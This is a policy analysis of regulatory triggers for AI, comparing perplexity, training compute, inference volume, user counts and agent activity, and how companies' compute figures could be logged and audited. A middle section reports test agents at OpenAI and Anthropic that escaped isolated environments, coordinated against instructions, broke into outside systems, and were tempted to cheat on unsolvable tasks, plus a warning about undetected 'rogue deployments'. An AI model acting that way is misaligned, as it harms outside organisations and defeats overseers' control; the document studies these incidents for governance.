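These objections count against capability tests as the first trigger, but they matter much less once another criterion has brought the developer under the law, because the regulator can then require access and repeat the tests as methods improve. Heim and Koessler would use training compute as the first trigger, and spending could serve the same purpose. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would allow testing well before release. But the plan is voluntary, and a company with something to hide would be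 the least likely to adopt a similar one.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measure that developers can take earlier than most capability tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on November 22 that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

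perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The loss in scaling laws is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. These limits would pace development rather than determine which companies a law covers. But a law could also use loss, by requiring a developer to notify the regulator once a model's loss on some reference text fell below a set level.

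A trigger set at a given loss would keep up with better algorithms, because a model that reaches that loss with less compute still meets it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right one. Loss is also available early, because developers can forecast it before a large run and measure it as the run proceeds.

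Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit because it misses the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, since a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving its model that way without changing its loss.

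If the reference text were computer code, a developer could game the measurement by leaving most code out of the first stage of training and adding it later. The measured model would predict code badly, even though the finished product might write it very well. A regulator could make this harder by keeping the reference text secret, but it would then need access to the model to run the measurement itself.

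The numbers are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage. Model A divides it into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, which is 3 bits per token, or 750 bits for the passage. Model B uses longer tokens, so it needs only 200, and has a perplexity of 10, which is about 3.3 bits per token, or about 664 bits for the passage. Model B predicts the passage better despite its higher perplexity. Measuring bits per character would solve this problem, but companies would still have to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which other developers can't use.

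Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model is used after release. A model's score on the reference text is the same whether it serves ten people or a hundred million, and whether it uses a thousand tokens on a problem or ten million. A perplexity trigger could replace training compute as a rough measure of capability, but a regulator concerned about inference would still have to count inference separately.

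## Whether risk grows with the amount of inference

Counting inference is worthwhile only if it helps a regulator judge danger, and whether it does is the first point of disagreement. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which Röttger and colleagues quote, states that systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model ...". Supporters of training compute rely on the mention of capabilities, and supporters of user counts rely on the mention of reach. The recital doesn't mention the amount of computation used to run a model.

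It helps to split the expected harm from a model into three factors:

expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use does harm × average damage when it does

The number of users and aggregate inference are both rough measures of the first factor. Per-task inference affects the other two, because a model that works longer on a problem can complete tasks it would otherwise fail, including harmful ones. Doubling the number of uses doubles the expected harm only if the other two factors stay the same, and they may not, because newer customers may use a model for quite different things than its first customers did.

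Biased answers are the clearest example of risk growing with inference, because the harm that Röttger and colleagues describe comes from ordinary use and grows with the number of users. But someone who asks ten times as many questions probably isn't ten times as likely to be persuaded, so a user count is a better measure of this harm than a token count.

### Hacking tests at larger budgets

The best evidence that danger grows with per-task inference comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives AISI's results for budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed 22 steps on average and finished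 the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished it. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps.

These results depended on the token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attack.

AISI also uses shorter exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes running some of these with up to 50 million tokens, alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

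Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore raised it about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. Almost anyone could still afford a budget large enough to matter, since an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

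AISI also estimates the longest task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. In tests at the smaller budget, AISI had found the length doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so small-budget tests would have shown this level of ability only in models released about a year later.

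McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's data to check when more tokens stop improving scores. They compared each model's score at the maximum budget with its score at half that budget, and called a curve nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at that rate. On the short exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were still improving at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, had leveled off, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps.

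Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but at a high score. AISI's earlier evaluation had found it still improving at 100 million tokens. The findings are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues used data from a newer version of the model, which had less room to improve.

The next table compares the hacking results with those from other tests. The last four rows show average gains for six models, from McFadyen and colleagues. Gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models.

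| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Under 30 million | 100 million | From no complete attacks to three in ten, for Mythos Preview |
| Short hacking exercises | 2.5 million | 50 million | From tasks of about 2 hours to tasks of about 14 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
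| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Here too, extra inference seemed to help most where an agent could check its own work, and it helped strong models more than weak ones. A large inference budget is therefore most worrying when a capable model uses it, which is a reason to combine per-task inference with a measure of capability.

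The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

These results give little support to a threshold for aggregate inference. Mythos Preview's ten attempts used at most a billion tokens and produced three complete attacks, or at most 333 million tokens per complete attack. The chatbot in the earlier example, which handles a trillion tokens a day, processes 333 million in 29 seconds. Counting tokens per session might not reveal the attacker either. In *When Agents Slow Down*, many separate sessions eventually made better use of a fixed budget than a single long session, so someone using a lot of inference on one problem could look like many ordinary customers.

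### The agents that left their test environments

AISI's models attacked simulated systems with permission. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests that should have been isolated from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working on an evaluation of 898 hacking tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents involved between July 7 and 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four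 private code repositories.

Counting users would not have identified this model as a risk, because it had none outside the company. Counting agents might not have either, since 1,200 is far below the 10,000 in the earlier example. A token count is harder to judge because the number of tokens the agents used isn't public. If each agent had used 10 million tokens a day, the total would have been 12 billion, less than a tenth of the 137 billion a day that would bring the example model to 10^25 FLOP in a year. At 100 million each, the total would have been 120 billion, still slightly short.

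OpenAI's customers use its models so much that the company would have passed almost any threshold for total inference. A trigger based on that total could therefore have placed OpenAI under oversight before the incident, which is all a trigger has to do. But the total would not have helped detect the incident, because customers' use would have hidden a week of activity by 1,200 agents.

The volume of agent activity did produce a warning sign on July 4, when it knocked out an internal software server that the agents were using to communicate. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the agents' messages, and the evaluations resumed. About a week later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day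 before the breach. That system monitors what agents are doing, which the volume of activity had not shown.

Per-task inference comes closer to explaining what went wrong. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the incident used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and that some agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The long reasoning may not have caused the bad behavior by itself, because an agent stuck on a task it can't solve uses more tokens and also has more reason to cheat. Either way, a very long run on a task that no model has solved seems worth a person's attention.

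The agents also shared discoveries and continued one another's attempts, although OpenAI had set them up to work separately. A limit on tokens per agent would have treated their work as many independent efforts and understated the computation behind the attack.

Anthropic's incidents were even harder to detect from the volume of use. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them only when it reviewed the transcripts in July. The two organizations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed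 them either.

About one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins, so risk grows with the amount of activity if nothing else changes. But the rate depends heavily on the safeguards. Both companies had run these tests without the full protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure, it found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A company with those protections could therefore run a hundred times as many agents as a company without them and still have fewer incidents.

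Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. A token threshold would not settle that question, because the research exemption applies at any volume of inference.

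Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evaluation group's study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge. Total inference could help to detect one, because any work a company's chips did beyond what its staff had authorized would need explaining. A regulator's annual threshold would be much too coarse for this, but the company could make the comparison every day.

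### AI research inside Anthropic

Internal use could also matter because it speeds up the development of stronger models. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on a combined index of benchmark scores.

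According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without that help, instead of twice. The estimate is uncertain, since other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

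This finding is the strongest argument for counting internal inference. A regulator who looked only at the size of training runs or the number of customers would not have learned why progress had sped up. A count of internal tokens would probably have drawn attention to Anthropic, because a model can't do much of a company's research without processing a great deal of text.

The count could not have shown how much faster the research was going, though. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so a regulator who saw token use and model performance rising together then could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Even METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed, before publication, most of the evidence they had found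 most informative, saying it could help competitors. If eleven weeks of access left METR with this much doubt, a single total would mainly help regulators decide where to investigate.

A threshold for internal inference might at least have triggered oversight earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic was responsible for deciding whether they had. An inference threshold would leave less room for judgment, and an outsider could check it.

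Experiments give mixed results on whether agents do better research with more tokens. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that researchers expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, to level off as models used more inference, but the scores kept rising. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each worked on an open-ended project, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. More tokens clearly help with well-defined engineering problems, but an agent may be unable to make good use of them when nobody has defined success.

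### When a few tokens are enough

Some of the worst uses of AI need very little inference, which is an argument against counting it. A chatbot could give a would-be poisoner dangerous advice in 1,000 tokens, a billionth of what the example chatbot handles in a day. Someone asking for information may also gain little from a large token budget. On HealthBench, all six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. But HealthBench doesn't test dangerous knowledge, and the gains on Humanity's Last Exam show that larger budgets help with some difficult questions.

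Even skilled technical work can be cheap. AISI found that a model could discover a five-step attack that gives an ordinary user of a computer system access to other users' data. Finding the attack cost less than £150 in tokens.

Ord argues that a criminal who steals a model to run a business needs a lot of inference every day, but one who wants help obtaining a chemical or biological weapon needs good results on only a few tasks. The second criminal can spend heavily on each task, so more models become strong enough to be useful. Per-task inference is therefore important for misuse, and aggregate inference is almost irrelevant.

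Attacks on many victims should use more tokens than an attack on one, but the total may still be small compared with ordinary use. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one hacker had used its coding agent against at least 17 organizations within a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000, according to The Star's *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025). If each of those attacks had needed 333 million tokens, as in AISI's simulation, the total would be about 5.7 billion tokens, or eight minutes of the example chatbot's traffic. The start-up in the earlier table, which runs 20,000 agents, uses more than that every day. An attack on 10,000 organizations would take about 3.3 trillion tokens, which would stand out in a single customer's account but could easily go unnoticed if the attacker spread it over thousands of accounts.

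Most tokens are used for harmless work, so a trigger based on total volume will mostly select companies whose customers use AI to write emails and software. Such a trigger is acceptable if the duty is to report a few figures, but high volume is a poor reason to assume that a company is dangerous.

### Which measure fits which harm

The table shows how well each of five measures tracks each of five harms. "Good" means that a higher figure usually goes with more of the harm, "partial" means that it does so only under some conditions, and "poor" means that the figure is little help in judging the harm. Agent activity covers the number of agent runs and the actions agents take with tools.

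| Harm | Training compute | Per-task inference | Aggregate inference | Number of users | Agent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread bias | Poor: weak models can be biased too | Poor: a short answer can be as biased as a long one | Partial: it rises with use, but a few heavy users can dominate it | Good: more people receive the biased answers | Poor: the harm comes from what people read |
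| Help to one malicious user | Partial: stronger models tend to give better help | Partial: it matters for difficult technical work, less for a short answer | Poor: one person's requests disappear in the total | Poor: one dangerous user is enough | Poor: advice may not involve an agent |
| Large cyber campaign | Partial: stronger models tend to hack better | Good: AISI's success rates rose with the budget | Partial: it may show in the attacker's account, but hardly in a model's total | Poor: one person can direct the campaign | Partial: attacks take many actions, but so does ordinary software work |
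| Automated AI research | Poor: its growth did not explain Anthropic's acceleration | Partial: it helps on well-defined tasks, less clearly on open-ended ones | Partial: internal use is informative, but customers' use can hide it | Poor: a few researchers can direct many agents | Good: it shows how much work agents do, though not how useful it is |
| Loss of control of agents | Partial: more capable agents can get around more safeguards | Partial: long runs drove OpenAI's incident, but a misconfiguration led to Anthropic's | Poor: dangerous runs are a tiny share of the total | Poor: an internal model may have no outside users | Partial: more runs mean more chances to fail, but safeguards can change the rate a hundredfold |

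## Whether inference and agent activity can be measured

A regulator that uses any of these measures as a trigger needs companies to produce the figure and someone independent to check it. Companies already keep many of the records, because they bill customers by the token and want to know how their expensive chips are used. But each unit measures something slightly different, and changing the counting rules can make a total several times larger or smaller.

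| Unit | Who has the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The company that serves the model | Text going into and out of the model |
| FLOP | Usually only the developer, which knows the model's design | Arithmetic |
| GPU-hours | The company using the chips, and the cloud company if it rents them | Time, whether or not the chips are busy |
| Energy | The data center's operator and its electricity supplier | Power for chips, cooling and everything else on the meter |
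| Users | The company behind the website, app or API | Accounts, or people as far as it can identify them |
| Agent-hours | The company running the agents, which may not be the model's developer | Time that agents spend on tasks |

### Tokens

Providers usually charge API customers by the token, so they have to count tokens accurately. Ansari found that in May 2026 four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) all reported the number of tokens in each request. They also gave separate figures for reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its answer, and for cached tokens, whose results the provider had already stored.

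Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes a total for its API traffic. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, or about 46 trillion a day, up 40% from three months before. At the same pace, traffic would grow almost fourfold in a year and fifteenfold in two, so a token threshold that covered only the largest providers when it became law could soon cover many smaller ones.

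The total covers API traffic, so it reveals little about what the Gemini app's billion monthly users do with the models, or how much Google's own staff use them. Converting it into computation requires knowing which models processed the tokens and how much of the text was cached.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which varies between models. In the perplexity example, a provider that switched from model A's tokenizer to model B's would report 20% less use even though its customers were doing the same things. A tokenizer built mainly from English text usually breaks other languages into more tokens, so a company serving mostly Thai speakers would reach a token threshold sooner than one serving the same number of English speakers.

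Outsiders can't always check a provider's token counts. Ansari notes that OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a request used but shows customers only a summary of the reasoning. A customer therefore has to trust the figure, and an auditor would need the provider's logs.

Some computation produces tokens that no user receives. To generate text faster, a provider can have a small model draft the next few tokens and a large model check them all at once. The large model discards the tokens that fail the check, which have used computation but don't appear in the answer. Ansari considered adding a method of accounting for these drafts to his taxonomy but left it out because none of the providers offered one and at most one academic source discussed it.

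### From tokens to computation

Caching causes the largest distortion, especially with agents. An agent's software typically sends the whole history of the task to the model at every step. Suppose the history grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. The model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 5.05 million. Only 100,000 of them are new. The provider can take the rest from its cache and charges less for them.

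Now take a provider that handles 10 trillion tokens in a day, a little over five hours of Google's API traffic. Suppose 90% of them are input and 80% of the input comes from the cache. That leaves 1.8 trillion tokens of new input and 1 trillion of output. With the earlier example model, which uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the day's total is either

all tokens: 10 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

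or

uncached tokens only: 2.8 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^11 = 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The first total is 3.6 times the second. Both rest on the simplifying assumptions that one model handles all the traffic and that every uncached token takes the same amount of arithmetic. Both leave out discarded drafts and the computation that relates each token to the text before it. The second also leaves out any computation for cached tokens.

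Relating tokens to earlier text can be a large part of the work. In a conventional design, it takes roughly

extra FLOP per token ≈ 4 × layers × width × tokens of earlier text

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token inside each layer. A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters. With 61,000 tokens of earlier text, the extra work comes to 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which doubles the cost of each new token. The earlier text counts in full here even if it all came from the cache, so cached text isn't really free. Many recent models use cheaper designs, and the right correction differs from one to the next.

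If a model uses only 100 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time, an outsider who knew only its full size would also overestimate the computation tenfold. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for the same day's traffic.

| What the rule counts | Tokens counted | FLOP in the day | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 5 |
| New input and output | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 18 |
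| New input and output, with 61,000 tokens of earlier text on average | 2.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 |
| Output only | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 50 |
| New input and output, wrongly using all of a trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 × 10^24 | Under 2 |

Counting new input tokens plus output tokens seems the best of these options for a rule meant to measure work. Counting every token would exaggerate the activity of agents that reread long histories, and counting only output would miss most of the work at a company whose models read millions of documents and write a one-line verdict on each.

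Ansari discusses a more detailed record for models that send each token through only a few of their many specialized parts, called experts. The provider could log which experts each token used, and the pattern might show whether a request involved, say, programming or long reasoning. He rates this "near-term", or two to three years away, because the models already generate the data but none of the providers he surveyed passes it on to customers.

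### GPU-hours and electricity

Counting GPU-hours doesn't require knowing how a model works, but the amount of arithmetic in a GPU-hour depends on how efficiently the company uses the chip. At 50% of an H100's peak speed, the day's 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 315,000 GPU-hours, or 13,100 chips running all day. Serving customers is often less efficient, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for the model's parameters to load from memory. At 10% of peak speed, the same work takes 1.6 million GPU-hours. A threshold in GPU-hours would therefore count the same work five times as heavily for a provider running at 10% as for one running at 50%.

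Total GPU-hours are harder to interpret when they combine different kinds of chip. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* puts a dollar value on the work done by a computer cluster that has supplied 246 GPU-years. The cluster's accounting system records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so the university has to apply the average price of all the chips installed in each period. That mix has changed from mostly A40s in 2023 to one dominated by the far more powerful H200s in 2026. A company that had never recorded chip types could have the same problem when reporting its GPU-hours to a regulator.

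Even a company with good records needs conversion factors to compare usage across different chips. If it replaces 100,000 old chips with 40,000 new ones that are three times as fast, its GPU-hours fall by 60% while its computing power rises by 20%. Counting each hour on a new chip as three hours on an old one would correct this, but the right ratio depends on the task. A new chip with much faster memory may improve text generation more than it improves training.

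GPU-hours can also include time when chips are idle. In a conference talk, Deshpande describes an audit of one fleet over two quarters, in which 293 of 510 machines never ran a workload. About 39% of the spending went on GPUs that were less than 5% busy. The large AI laboratories presumably waste less, but a law would still have to specify whether it counted the hours a company paid for or the hours its chips were in use.

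Electricity use has the advantage that utilities, which are outside the AI company, already measure it. The 13,100 H100s in the example would draw about 9 megawatts at their maximum of 700 watts each, before cooling and other equipment. A utility would almost certainly notice a customer of that size, but its meter wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users.

Splitting the energy among individual requests is much harder. Ansari gives this the lowest of his four ratings, "speculative". Data centers have meters and chips have power sensors, but none of the four providers reports energy by request. One chip usually works on many requests at once, so the provider would need a rule for dividing the power among them. Ansari thinks the rating could rise within two years if European energy reporting rules pressured providers. A trigger based on a company's yearly electricity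 use wouldn't need this detail, though it would count training and inference together.

### Users and hours worked by agents

Röttger and colleagues have worked out how companies could count a model's users, but companies tend to publish figures for a whole product. The Gemini app's billion monthly users don't all use the same model, and a company can change the model behind an app without telling anyone. To measure each model's reach, a regulator would need the company to record which models each account used.

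Agent-hours are harder to define. Suppose an agent takes three hours to fix a program. It spends one hour generating text, an hour and a half waiting for tests to run, and half an hour waiting for a person's approval. Meanwhile, six subagents each generate text for half an hour. The company could report three agent-hours (from start to finish), four (the time spent generating text) or six (the running time of all seven agents). If the provider made the model generate text twice as fast, the second figure would fall to two, even though the agents had done the same work.

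The model's provider often can't tell how many agents a customer is running. It sees a series of requests from the customer's account, but the customer's software determines whether they come from one agent or fifty and what happens between requests. The start-up in the earlier table runs 20,000 agents on another developer's model. That developer could report the tokens but might have to guess the number of agents.

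Agents that run for a long time don't necessarily have much autonomy to decide things without a person. One agent may work for ten hours on a narrow instruction, while another may make a payment within a minute. The UK AI Security Institute's task lengths measure what agents can do in tests, not how much freedom people give them at work. A company could record how long its agents go between human instructions, or what share of their actions a person approves. Approvals are easy to count, but the count can mislead because people may approve actions without reading them.

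Providers already have part of what they need to count agents' actions. When an agent uses a tool, such as a web browser or a payment system, it sends a structured request known as a tool call. Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to some of the records around these calls, and Ansari considers the technique ready for use. The signature lets the provider check whether anyone has altered a record since its model produced it. In the products now sold, however, outside auditors can't run this check themselves, and a signed list of calls wouldn't show which ones mattered.

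### How ready the methods are

In a taxonomy published in September 2026, Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. He calls fifteen "currently deployable", including token counting. He rates two more as near-term, says two need five to ten years of research, and calls one, energy monitoring by request, speculative.

"Deployable" here means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Token counts are rated deployable because customers receive them with their bills. Providers and customers therefore both have a reason to care about the count, but only for requests that someone pays for. No customer would notice if a laboratory undercounted its own agents' tokens.

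Ansari assesses how each method would fare against different opponents, whom he groups by role (users, developers, companies that run models, and people who modify models) and by resources (low, medium or high). Most of the deployable methods rely on the cooperation of the company running the model. Against a company with the resources of a state, he rates none of the twenty methods adequate and only three partly effective: signed tool calls, limits on a customer's rate of use, and secure hardware that certifies which program it ran. Such a company could run models in its own data centers and never report the token counts.

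That result matters greatly for a treaty between rival governments. A domestic law would usually apply to a company that has a public reputation, outside auditors and employees who might report fraud. Tax authorities rely on companies' own books under similar conditions.

One author made the ratings, and a second person independently rated seven of the twenty, chosen at random. They agreed exactly on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, which included the signing of tool calls. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted the same. Ansari warns against reading much into a figure from such a small sample. The rating for token counting is the easiest to accept, because anyone can check it in the providers' public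 documentation.

### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes collecting several of these measures at once. An AI company would record every job on its chips in one database, publish a summary about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. The plan is meant to slow AI development by having companies move computing power away from making models more capable, and the disclosures would let competitors and the public see whether a company had done so. The same records could support a trigger based on inference.

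Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on which of four kinds of work the job belongs to:

| Kind of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The person responsible, the code and data, any agents or jobs it started, and the agent that started it, if any |
| External inference (serving customers) | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the results feed into training |
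| Internal inference (the company's own use) | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The model, the number of tokens, and the jobs it was checking |

The links between jobs are the most useful data for measuring agents. An auditor could use them to trace a chain from a person to an agent, then to a training experiment, and then to further agents. The company could then report how many of its research jobs an agent had started and how far each one was from the last human instruction. That would be a better guide to automated research than a count of agent-hours, although a thousand trivial experiments would still score higher than one important one.

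The company would next convert all the chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, estimate how much capacity was idle, and sort the jobs by purpose. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, and 2% to customer traffic that is also used for training. Safeguards that check for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

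The example has no separate figure for internal inference. The database would record it, but the summary divides research by whether it improves capabilities, so inference by agents writing code for the next model is counted in the same 64% as the training run. A regulator using an inference-based trigger would have to ask for the inference figure separately.

A law with an inference threshold would also have to avoid double counting. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes the attempts a model makes at problems during reinforcement learning, which European law already counts towards the training total. Unless a law counted that computation as only training or only inference, the same GPU-hours could push a developer over both a training threshold and an inference threshold.

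Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate rather than a measured result, and it assumes that companies accept the stronger audits. They worry most that a company would use compute outside the audited system or label capabilities research as something else.

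How much a 6% error matters depends on what the measurement is for. If the error is 6% of all a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about four days and possibly defeat a limit on training. For a trigger based only on whether a company is a very large user of inference, the error would matter to the few companies near the threshold. Mislabeling the purpose of research also matters less for this trigger, since agents use the same number of GPU-hours whether the company calls their work safety or capabilities.

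The plan is still a sketch. Larsen and Dean (2026) said in a repost on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that they had published it quickly because the matter was urgent and that they weren't very confident in any particular detail.

### Checking a company's figures

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. A post on the forum LessWrong, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, is more optimistic. It notes that AI companies already log experiments and jobs, and suggests that letting inspectors read those logs may be enough to give them a clear view.

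Auditors could learn a good deal from the logs, but logs can be incomplete. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into checking that the compute the auditor can see is used as the company claims and checking that the company isn't using any more. A company might rent chips from a cloud provider the auditor doesn't know about, or send its research tasks to another developer's model, in which case the inference would appear in the other developer's records as ordinary customer traffic.

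Outside estimates of compute could reveal that a company had left a whole data center out of its reporting, though they would probably miss a few thousand chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and inference. It separates use from ownership because some developers mainly rent their chips.

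*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that current GPUs provide only limited measurements that an outsider can trust. An auditor mostly sees what the company's own software recorded.

One proposed remedy is to make the company commit to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will ask for. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that capture the data traffic between machines. The company keeps the captured data, which may contain trade secrets and customers' text, and gives the auditor only a signed hash of it, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. Later the auditor picks records at random, and the company must load them into a secure system that checks them and reveals only an agreed summary.

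Random checks work well against large frauds. If 1% of the records are false and a check always detects a false one, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 for the same chance. A trigger based on total inference depends on the large amounts, so a modest sample could be enough.

Another approach is to measure the chips from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses current without cutting into the cable, around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, even when he used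 five methods to disguise it. When he hid training by alternating it with inference, the model caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

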